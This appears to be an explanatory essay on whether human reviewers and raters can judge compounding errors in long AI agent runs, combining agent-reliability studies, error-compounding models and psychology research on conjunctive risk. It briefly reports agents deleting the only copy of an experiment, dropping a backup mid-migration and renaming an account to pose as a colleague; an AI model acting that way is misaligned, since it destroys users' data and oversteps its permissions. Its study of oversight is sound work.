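# Can human overseers judge compounding errors in long-horizon agent plans?

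## What an overseer of an AI agent is asked to judge

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps with tools, mostly ordinary ones such as a command line, a web browser, a database connection or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which produces an answer for someone to read, an agent changes the things it works on, and its later steps build on those changes. People oversee agents by approving their plans, allowing or refusing their actions and grading their finished work. Developers use some of those grades to train the next agent.

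Psychologists have reported for decades that people reason badly about long chains of probabilities, steady percentage growth, and effects that accumulate slowly or arrive late. An agent's run of several dozen steps can involve all of these. These weaknesses were found in laboratory puzzles and may not carry over to reviewing agents. Whether they do affects how much anyone should rely on human approval of an agent's work.

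### Steps, plans and trajectories

A step is one action by the agent, together with the reasoning before it and the result the agent observes afterwards. The agent issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, repeating this until the job ends or something stops it. A plan is the set of steps an agent proposes before carrying them out. A trajectory is the record of the steps it took.

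Definitions of an agent vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, defines the agent more narrowly as the model plus the prompting that turns its output into actions. It calls the surrounding software, which runs the tools, stores notes and retries whatever failed, the harness. The broader definition is more useful for questions of oversight because an overseer has to judge what the agent and harness produce together.

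In a hypothetical case, a retailer asks an agent to move its customer database from an ageing system to a new one, and the agent needs 60 steps to do it.

| Steps | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | Reads the old database and lists its tables and fields |
| 9–15 | Works out which old field goes where and writes the conversion scripts |
| 16–20 | Makes a backup and creates empty tables in the new system |
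| 21–45 | Converts and copies the customer records, in 25 batches |
| 46–54 | Counts records, compares samples, repairs what looks wrong |
| 55–58 | Switches the website, the billing software and the help desk to the new system |
| 59–60 | Deletes the old database, then the backup |

At step 12 the agent writes a rule that treats two records with the same email address as one customer and keeps the newer delivery address. The rule is right for most of the duplicates but wrong for a couple who share an email account, or a small firm whose five buyers all use the office email, and some weeks later a parcel goes to the wrong address.

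This is a long-horizon task more because its steps build on one another than because there are 60 of them. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, adds a restriction. It counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. The 25 batches of copying are not quite separate in this way, because every batch runs through the scripts from steps 9 to 15, which include the rule about email addresses.

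Chen and colleagues also distinguish the length of a task from the length of a model's context, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. A harness can fit a long task into a short context by summarising or dropping earlier steps. At step 50, the agent may therefore be checking its work against a summary of step 12 instead of the rule itself, and a person who reads the trajectory afterwards may see more of the earlier steps than the agent could.

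Agents now take on long tasks with little or no help along the way. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents were finishing 46% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They also failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), so task length is a poor guide to where an agent will fail.

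METR states an agent's "time horizon" in the time that a human expert would need. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Anthropic measured a different quantity, how long its coding agent, Claude Code, runs between human contributions, and found a median of around 45 seconds. Runs at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A reviewer may therefore face a record of work that would have taken an expert an afternoon but that the agent may have produced in under an hour.

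### Before, during and after the run

An overseer is any person who judges an agent's work. We call her a reviewer when the agent is in use and a rater when her judgement is used in training, though the same person may do both. She can judge the work at three points, and she knows different things at each.

Before the run, the retailer's head of IT reads the plan, which Claude Code presents for approval in a separate dialogue from its requests to run single commands. She has a page or two of text and whatever she knows about the company, such as that the billing software is fragile or that the sales staff type delivery notes into the wrong field. She has no results to check yet. "Remove duplicate customers" is one line among sixty, and the rule for removing them does not exist yet. She has to predict whether the company will end up with a working database if the agent starts from this plan.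 Corrections are easiest at this point, since they only require changing a line of text.

Even this much planning is difficult for some long tasks. METR describes the typical multi-hour task as something like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A reviewer who approves a plan for such work approves only a direction and the first few steps, because the rest depends on what the agent finds.

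During the run, the reviewer decides whether a single command may go ahead. She has its exact text, often with a reason from the agent, and can read the earlier steps if she takes the time to scroll back. At step 12 she could read the duplicate rule itself, which the plan did not show her. At step 30 she sees a request to load the tenth batch of customers. Nothing is wrong with that command itself, but whether it does any harm depends on a script that she approved, or never opened, at step 12.

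Researchers who study agents are limited to the same narrow view. For part of its study, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) and estimated that 0.8% of them were irreversible. It could examine the calls only in isolation, without reconstructing how they combined into longer sequences. Such a scheme would count loading a batch of records at step 30 as reversible, which is correct at that point but not after step 60, when the old database and the backup are gone.

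Approving every action also becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and suggests this difficulty as one reason for the drop. Experienced users of Claude Code tend instead to let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. They then have to notice for themselves when their judgement is needed, because the agent no longer pauses for approval.

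Since August 2026, many users no longer see most of these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), on most individual and team plans a classifier (an automatic check by another model) now examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on, and it rates deleting rows from a production database at seven on its ten-point scale of harm. The retailer's migration is such a change. The classifier is also meant to catch commands like step 59. The duplicate rule at step 12 is harder to catch, because a script that fills empty tables in a new system destroys nothing when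 it runs.

After the run, the overseer has the trajectory: sixty actions, their outputs, the agent's reasoning where the developer records it, and the state of the new database. She no longer has to predict what the agent will do, but she doesn't have time to read everything and doesn't know what will happen later. If she rates the migration on the afternoon it finishes, the record counts look fine and the parcel has not yet gone astray.

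One METR evaluation of a model involves about a thousand runs. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may have passed without doing the task as intended, and several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle their scores. Most runs don't get this second review. Scoring only the outcome, as pass or fail, takes less work, but Chen and colleagues observe across the literature that such signals grow less informative as tasks get longer. A "fail" after sixty steps does not show which step was to blame. Developers and evaluators have responded by collecting judgements on individual steps, but where people supply those judgements, they must again decide whether each step was a good idea.

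### From ratings to training

A reviewer's mistake affects one company's database, but a rater's mistake can spread further because developers use raters' verdicts to train the agent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two attempts at the same task and mark the better one, or give each attempt a score. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts, so that it gives high scores to work that raters would probably have liked. The agent practises on many tasks, the reward model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People look at only a small share of the attempts, but their habits of judgement influence the scores of all of them through the reward model. If raters do not recognise the duplicate rule as a mistake, and like the tidy database it produced, training makes the agent more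 likely to write such rules.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided. People need this help when an agent does in an hour what a rater could not check in a day, or works in a field the rater does not know. Some methods split a large judgement into smaller ones that a person can manage. Others have AI models criticise the work or argue about it in front of a human judge. These methods give the person an easier question or better material for answering the original one, but they still depend on human judgement at some point. Their designers therefore need to know which questions people still get wrong even with help.

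### The argument in four premises

The worry about human oversight of long tasks is an argument with four premises:

1. Errors in long tasks compound: their effect on the final result grows with the number of steps.
2. People misjudge compounding.
3. The misjudgement appears when people review the work of agents.
4. The training and deployment of agents depend on that human judgement.

Together, these premises imply that people would be approving plans that are likely to fail and rewarding agents for work whose faults had not yet appeared. But any one premise could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

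Errors might not compound, because agents find and repair their own mistakes, which engineers call recovery. In the retailer's case, the sample checks at steps 46 to 54 could turn up the missing customers, and the agent could rewrite the rule and copy the records again. People might misjudge compounding only in psychologists' puzzles, and do better with familiar material or with practice.

Even if people generally misjudge how errors compound, they may not do so when reviewing agents. The head of IT does not calculate probabilities when she reads a plan. She may rely on how earlier migrations went, or distrust every agent on principle, and either habit could prevent the error. Her review could also go wrong for reasons unrelated to compounding, most obviously boredom. An experiment in which reviewers miss an agent's mistakes is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that they misjudge chains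 of steps.

Companies decide, in part, how much depends on human judgement. When an automatic test determines whether a task succeeded, or a classifier determines which commands may run, a reviewer's poor sense of probability does less damage. But someone still had to choose the test and decide that the classifier was good enough.

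## How errors compound over the steps of a task

The first premise, that errors in long tasks compound, covers three processes. Each follows different math, and a reviewer has to look for each one in a different place.

### Three routes

A chain of steps succeeds only if every step succeeds, which makes its success a "conjunctive event". The retailer's migration needs a complete list of tables, working scripts, a usable backup and a clean switch of the website, and excellent scripts do not make up for a missing table. Each added step is another chance to fail, even if it is as reliable as the others and no error influences another.

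Small harms can also build up into a stock, a total that some steps add to and others reduce. Suppose the duplicate rule wrongly merges four customers in every batch of a thousand. No batch fails, and a reviewer who opens one finds 996 records in order. After 25 batches the new database holds 100 damaged records, less whatever the agent repairs at steps 46 to 54. The harm grows in proportion to the number of batches. Whether it ruins the task depends on how much the owner can tolerate, since a hundred misdirected parcels are a nuisance for a retailer but could be dangerous for a pharmacy.

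Amplification occurs when an error makes later errors more likely or larger. At step 48, the agent might find orders whose customers no longer exist in the new database and attach those orders to the remaining customer records. The faulty addresses then lead to faulty order histories and, once the billing software switches over, faulty invoices. An error that grew by 5% at each step after step 12 would be about ten times its original size by step 60.

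The duplicate rule can do harm by all three routes, but the remedies differ. More reliable steps make a longer chain possible. A stock of errors stays small if someone fixes them as fast as they appear. When errors amplify, early repair matters because fixing the same error takes much less work at step 15 than at step 50.

### The baseline for a chain

Suppose each step has the same probability p of being right, given that the steps before it were right, and that no later step repairs an error. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of success first falls below 50% at 69 steps. At that rate, all 60 steps of the migration go right in about 55% of runs. To raise that figure to 95%, the agent would have to average no more than about one error in 1,170 steps.

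*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task an agent can complete. The longest task is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where s is the required success rate for the whole task and p is the success rate per step. The results for s = 0.5 are as follows:

| Chance that a step is right | Steps at which success falls below one half |
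|---|---|
| 98% | 35 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 139 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Halving an agent's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks it can complete. A test of single steps would show hardly any difference between an agent that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time, yet the second can manage tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues concluded that progress that looks slow on short tests may be fast when measured by the length of work an agent can finish. An overseer who watches an agent do short jobs therefore learns little about its reliability on long ones unless she can tell 99% from 99.9%.

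### A half-life for agents

Steps are awkward units because one command may do the work of ten. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) instead measured tasks by how long they take a human expert, as METR does, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that time. Survival analysis calls this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the agent has a half-life h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of completing a task of t minutes is one half raised to the power t/h. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, however finely the work is divided into steps.

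The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in its data at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord judged that ratio, about 0.25, close enough to the prediction given the noise. Across models, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 80% horizon at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon, so agents failed on short tasks somewhat more often than a constant hazard implies. Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

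Ord has since given up the half-life model's assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he concluded that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works, so it does better on tasks beyond its 50% horizon than the model suggests. If that were true, a reviewer could reasonably check the later steps of a long task less closely.

Success rates that fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard (chance of error at each step) predicts do not show that an agent becomes less likely to err as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that any error fails the task, and that an agent errs at a constant rate of 1% of steps in half of its tasks and 10% in the other half. It completes 63% of ten-step tasks. If all tasks shared one constant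 hazard, it would complete 39% of twenty-step tasks, but it completes 47%, because most of those successes come from the easy half. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao also proved that, for a broad family of models, the usual success curves are compatible even with a hazard that rises within tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks help to separate these possibilities. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single attempt at a comparable two-hour task. Both sides of this comparison contain the same mixture of easy and hard tasks, so the mixture does not bias the result. If the hazard falls during a task, the single two-hour attempt should succeed more often, and if it rises, less often. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model with clear evidence of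 a falling hazard. For five frontier models in METR's earlier data, the test favoured a hazard that rises for at least part of a task. In the later data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test assumes that separate attempts fail independently and that a two-hour task resembles a one-hour task continued, and the data cannot confirm either assumption. Zhao suggests observing the same task at several lengths.

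### The argument that compounding dooms language models

The best-known use of pⁿ in AI is an argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who claimed on a 2023 slide that autoregressive language models are doomed. Such models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on those before it. If every token has some small chance of making the answer unacceptable, and no later token can correct it, the chance that the text stays acceptable shrinks exponentially with its length. At one error per thousand tokens, only 37% of thousand-token answers would be acceptable. Training can lower the error rate, but on this argument a long enough text will almost certainly fail at any rate above zero. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) still treats this as the main objection to such models.

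Critics have mostly disputed the assumption that a model cannot recover from an error, rather than the arithmetic. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an early and admittedly rough reply, points out that a model doesn't need to reproduce one exact sequence, because many sequences make sense. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, discusses hard external checkers, such as the software that verifies mathematical proofs written in the language Lean. When the checker rejects a step, the model can go back and try another, so the error doesn't carry into later steps.

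Both replies seem right to me, though neither applies to every task. The migration has many acceptable outcomes, but a customer database that confuses two people is not one of them, and no checker can determine whether two customers with the same email address are the same person. LeCun's conclusion holds exactly when errors are unrecoverable, so we need to measure how often agents recover from errors.

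### What agents do after a mistake

The most detailed measurements come from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use (command-line terminal tasks) and biological data analysis, and released a benchmark built from them, called TRAVERSE. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps, and some runs reached 200. They counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision that was wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that led away from any path that could still solve the task.

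In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, a rate roughly 14 times as high. In computer use, the error rate rose from 5.3% to 58.1%, roughly 11 times as high. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When nothing in the environment had visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

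Yet at these rates, a streak of wrong steps lasts only about two steps on average. The agent then does something correct again, often building on work it has already damaged. Rahman and colleagues therefore counted a run as recovered only if it solved the task. In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who reads the end of a failed run will usually see sensible behavior.

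Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one, because failing tests and error messages led them to correct course. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task in only 19% of runs with a mistake. Noticing a mistake and repairing it are thus separate abilities, and repair depends a good deal on feedback from the environment. Rahman and colleagues describe their recovery and detection figures as directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

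The data also show signs of the stock route. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure had no single turning point and built up over several weak decisions. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context had filled up and the agent deleted files or freed resources to continue.

The jump from 3% to 40% does not by itself prove amplification, because differences in task difficulty can affect it, as they do the success curves. If some runs are difficult throughout, wrong steps will cluster in those runs without one causing the next. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives better evidence that errors cause further errors. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was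 wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored only whether it added the new number correctly to whatever total it had. Larger models were no less susceptible.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. A reasoning agent may therefore avoid imitating its earlier mistakes, but it can still amplify an error in the other way, by working competently on a database that step 12 has already damaged.

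### Faster and slower than the baseline

In a chain without recovery, amplification doesn't lower the chance of success below pⁿ, because the first error already decides the outcome. Anything that follows can only increase the damage or make it harder to repair. Success falls faster than pⁿ only if steps become less reliable before any error has occurred, or if the task tolerates a few errors but fails when they accumulate over a longer run.

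Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, reported such a fall. They ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in four classes of length, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours, and collected 23,392 runs. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If the long tasks (half an hour to two hours) contain about four times as many steps, it should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it completed 22%. If the medium tasks are twice as long as the short ones, Mistral Nemo should have completed 29% of them, but it completed 12%. Khanal and colleagues attribute the gap to agents persisting in an error once they have made it, but for the reason just given, this cannot be the whole explanation.

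The pattern is also less general than those two cases suggest. When the fourfold calculation is repeated for all ten models, eight complete more of the long tasks than predicted. DeepSeek V3, one of the three strongest, was predicted to complete 74% but completed 85%. Mistral Nemo, which fell far below the prediction on medium tasks, comes out slightly above it on long ones. These comparisons depend heavily on the multipliers two and four, which are guesses. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. On a score that gives credit for partial completion, software work fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

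Some of the decline may have a cause other than compounding. The model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on very long ones. Few errors can have accumulated by then, so longer tasks may be harder from the start.

Chen and colleagues also conclude in their survey that independent compounding is a useful null model but not a law. Their strongest example is Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. The average of such runs might look like a smooth decline, but an overseer judges a single run, which is probably either fine or beyond recovery.

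### A million steps without an error

The baseline can also fail because someone designs the work so that it doesn't hold. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that made an error on one move in a thousand would almost certainly fail within the first few thousand moves.

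The system gave each move to a fresh agent, which saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. Several agents proposed each move independently, and the system accepted a proposal once it led every rival by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were signs of confusion. If each proposal is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At p = 99% and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million, and 60 such steps would all succeed 99.99% of the time. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. The system made every move correctly, using a small and inexpensive model.

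Voting across repeated attempts works when the attempts rarely go wrong on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues had a model try the same 10,000 moves twice, and it got no move wrong both times. They also supplied the strategy, so no agent had to decide what the task required.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found the limit of the method on a different puzzle, in which two rows of checkers have to change places. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models chose wrongly more than half the time. Adding votes on such a move makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and an agent that sees only the current position cannot discover the mistake afterwards. With o4-mini, single-move agents failed on puzzles of more than 143 moves. Pushkin and Abbé extended the limit to 195 moves by letting agents look eight moves ahead whenever their proposals disagreed, so that they could see the consequences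 of a bad choice.

The migration contains both kinds of step. Copying a batch of records is like moving a disk, and comparing independent attempts would expose a slip. Writing the duplicate rule is a hard step. If the retailer asked five copies of the agent to write it, all five might well match customers by email address, and their agreement would look like evidence that the rule was right.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

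A model with three states brings these findings together. A run is clean if it contains no uncorrected error, contaminated if it contains an error that someone could still repair, and failed if repair is no longer possible. At each step a clean run has some chance e of becoming contaminated. A contaminated run has a chance r of becoming clean again and a chance f of failing for good. When f is zero, the share of runs that are clean after n steps is

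r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)ⁿ.

The table applies the model to the 60 steps of the migration and to a job ten times as long.

| Error rate per step (e) | Repair per step (r) | Permanent loss per step (f) | Clean after 60 steps | Clean after 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 55% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | none | 84% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 5% | none | 91% | 91% |
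| 1% | 5% | 5% | 71% | 5% |

A 5% chance of repair at each step helps the migration more than halving the error rate does, even though an error survives any given step 19 times out of 20. Over 600 steps, the share of clean runs levels off at r/(r + e) with repair but falls towards zero without it. Even with repair, the share keeps declining if errors can become permanent. In the last row, the agent is as good at repair as in the third, but each error is as likely to become irreversible as to be repaired.

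The 5% figure is an assumption, but a reasonable one. It implies that 64% of the runs that contain an error have been corrected by the end, a little below the 72% that Rahman and colleagues found for software agents and far above the 19% they found for computer use. If the 45% of migrations that contain an error were corrected at the software rate, 87% of all runs would end well, compared with 63% at the computer-use rate, even though the agents make the same number of initial mistakes in both cases.

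Real repairs cluster at certain steps. In the migration, they occur mostly at steps 46 to 54, where the agent compares samples. Steps 59 and 60 delete the old database and the backup, so every run that is still contaminated then fails. In the third row of the table, 16% of runs reach step 58 with an error that someone could still correct. A review at that point that caught half of these errors would raise the share of clean runs to about 92%. The same review time at step 30 would help much less, because most of the copying and all of the agent's own checks are still to come.

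Agents sometimes destroy their own means of recovery. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that dropped the backup during a database migration before it had finished transferring the data. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of them irreversible. The benchmark scored one of these runs as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, had cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

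Restoring agents from a backup does not guarantee recovery. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and judged that restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent's state also does not undo its effects on the outside world. One agent in a simulated company was trying to reach a colleague. It changed the name on the account it was using to the colleague's name, sent its question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Resetting the agent would not have changed the account name back.

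To judge a plan, then, an overseer has to estimate how often the agent errs, whether anyone would detect an error, whether the agent could repair it, and when repair stops being possible. A written plan helps show when repair stops being possible, because anyone can see what step 59 does, but it gives almost no information about the error rate. The migration plan is most misleading about detection. It includes a count of the records, but a wrong merge lowers the count exactly as a correct one does, so the check would pass.

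## Estimating the chance that every step succeeds

Even if the retailer's head of IT knew how often each step of the migration goes wrong, she would still have to combine sixty small risks into one judgement of the plan. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied how people combine risks, mostly using problems about marbles, floods and car engines.

### Seven draws from a bag

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between gambles. One gamble depended on a single event, such as drawing a red marble from a bag that was 50% red. Another depended on a series of events, such as drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble replaced before the next draw. A significant majority chose the series, even though its chance of success was 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

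In a third gamble, only 10% of the marbles were red, and the player won by drawing at least one red in seven tries. The chance of that is 52%, yet most people preferred the single draw at 50%. Psychologists call such an event disjunctive because any one of several things is enough to cause it. A migration's failure is also disjunctive if nobody repairs errors. Someone who overestimates the chance that all sixty steps succeed therefore underestimates the chance that at least one fails.

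All three gambles have within two percentage points of a 50% chance of winning, so people who chose badly gave up very little. Their choices show the direction of the error but hardly its size. A person would prefer the seven draws if they believed the chance of winning was anything above 50%, so their estimate could be too high by three points or by thirty.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attributed both results to anchoring, in which people start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. In the seven-draw bet, that number is 90%. They also cited Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1972) for the general tendency to overestimate the probability of conjunctive events.

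An unfinished calculation can also act as an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order, presumably because the first few multiplications give a larger result. The correct answer is 40,320. A reviewer who starts multiplying 99% by itself gets a similarly misleading start, because the product is still about 95% after five steps.

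Tversky and Kahneman thought this bias mattered especially for planning. A new product succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs, so they expected people to be too optimistic about whether a plan will work and whether a project will finish on time. They inferred this from gambles and numerical estimates, and offered no experiment on plans.

### Averaging a production line

*Is there something special with probabilities?* (Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer, 2015) used a task closer to a plan, a whisky production line with four independent steps. Some students saw the chance that each step went right and judged the chance that a bottle came through without any error. Others saw the chance of an error at each step and judged the chance of at least one error. If the steps succeed 95%, 98%, 100% and 99% of the time, the whole line succeeds 92% of the time.

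Before any training, most answers erred toward the average of the steps' chances, which for that line would be 98%. Averaging explains Bar-Hillel's bets as well as anchoring does, because the average of seven 90% chances is 90%. The students did lower their estimates somewhat to account for the length of the chain. Among the ten who judged error-free production in the first experiment, the additive rule that best fitted a typical student gave about three quarters of the average of the four chances. On a typical line, that is roughly 64%, while the right answer was about 51%. Discounting an average gives much the same result as adjusting too little from an anchor, so four-step lines do not distinguish the two explanations well.

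The difference matters for plans that contain steps which cannot fail. If ten steps each succeed 97% of the time, all ten succeed 74% of the time. Adding fifty trivial steps that always work leaves that chance at 74% but raises the average step's success rate from 97% to 99.5%, so a reader who averages would judge the longer plan safer. Agents' plans contain many such trivial steps. For example, the first eight steps of the migration only read the old database and list what is in it.

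People sometimes make a more extreme mistake and rate a combination of events as more probable than one of the events alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, proposed another cause for this mistake, representativeness. A combination can match people's picture of a situation better than one of its parts does. If they are right, details that make a plan a more convincing story could make it seem more likely to succeed, although every added requirement can only lower its real chance of success. Juslin and colleagues doubt that representativeness is the main cause. They cite experiments in which people made the mistake just as often when representativeness could not have guided them, and they attribute the mistake to the difficulty of multiplying in one's head.

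In the first experiment, practice reduced the students' typical error from 23 percentage points to 9. They judged sixty more lines and saw the correct answer after each one. Only some of those who judged error-free production seem to have learned to multiply. Students who saw error rates mostly learned to add them up and report a little less than the total. This works well for small risks. For example, 5%, 2%, 0% and 1% add up to 8%, and the right answer is 7.8%.

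Participants did best when Juslin and colleagues converted each risk to a logarithmic scale, on which the risks of independent steps can be added. The twelve students who used the scale did better than the others from the start and were almost perfect after training. On this scale, 100 points correspond to an even chance of failure, and a step with a 1% error rate scores 1.45 points. Sixty such steps total 87 points, while ten steps with a 3% error rate total 44.

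Juslin and colleagues concluded that people often understand that risks combine but can't do the arithmetic unaided. If so, a calculator would fix most of the problem in the laboratory. It would help the head of IT less, because she doesn't have the error rate of each step on a screen, as the students did. She also lacks their practice, since few people review sixty migration plans and promptly learn how each one turned out.

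### One per cent a year

A repeated risk compounds in the same way as errors in a chain of steps. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 0.99³⁰, or 74%, chance of staying dry throughout a thirty-year mortgage, and so a 26% chance of flooding at least once. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps, and repairs none, has the same 26% chance of failing a thirty-step task.

Few people calculate cumulative risk correctly. In 1997, Doyle compared people's estimates of cumulative risk with their own accounts of how they had reached them. According to Juslin and colleagues, many people added up the yearly risks, some gave the average, and some started from the risk for one year and moved part of the way towards the right answer. Only a negligible minority applied the correct rule. Juslin and colleagues interpret earlier studies the same way, including one by Shaklee and Fischhoff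 on contraception. A contraceptive method that fails 5% of its users each year would fail about 40% of them within ten years.

Averaging underestimates cumulative risk, and adding overestimates it. For a risk of 1% a year over thirty years, averaging gives 1% and adding gives 30%. De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues found both kinds of error in an online survey about floods, reported in *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*. They randomly assigned respondents to either judge the cumulative risk first or make a choice first. The judgements formed two clusters, one severely underestimating the risk and the other moderately overestimating it. This pattern would arise if some respondents stayed near the yearly figure and others added. Those who underestimated the risk also made riskier choices.

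Many respondents thus underestimate cumulative risk, but others do not. If two reviewers read the same sixty-step plan, one might think it nearly certain to succeed while the other thinks it somewhat less likely to succeed than it is. The average of their estimates could be about right even though both estimates are wrong.

People's judgement of a risk also depends on the period they consider. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein considered why drivers did not wear seat belts. About one car trip in 100,000 ended in a disabling injury and about one in 3.5 million in death, so leaving the belt off for any one trip could seem reasonable. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33% and the chance of death was 1%. In a pilot study, people asked to consider a lifetime of driving were more favourable to seat belts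 than people who considered one trip at a time. Slovic and colleagues left open whether the change in attitude would last or affect behaviour.

A reviewer who approves an agent's commands one by one is like a driver who thinks only about the risk of a single trip. Each command carries so little risk that refusing it would seem fussy, and no one asks her to judge the whole run.

Bad arithmetic may not be the only reason people underestimate cumulative risk. Knäuper, Kornik and colleagues (2005) argued in *Motivation Influences the Underestimation of Cumulative Risk* that motives also contribute. Drivers and homeowners want their own risks to be small, as does a head of IT who has promised a new database by the end of the month. A rater whose pay doesn't depend on her decision has less reason for optimism. If motives explain much of the underestimation, studies of personal risks will overstate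 raters' bias.

### Branches missing from the tree

In all these experiments, participants could see every risk they had to combine. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied what happens when some of the risks are missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw the whole tree, while others saw one of two versions with three of the named branches removed. All estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

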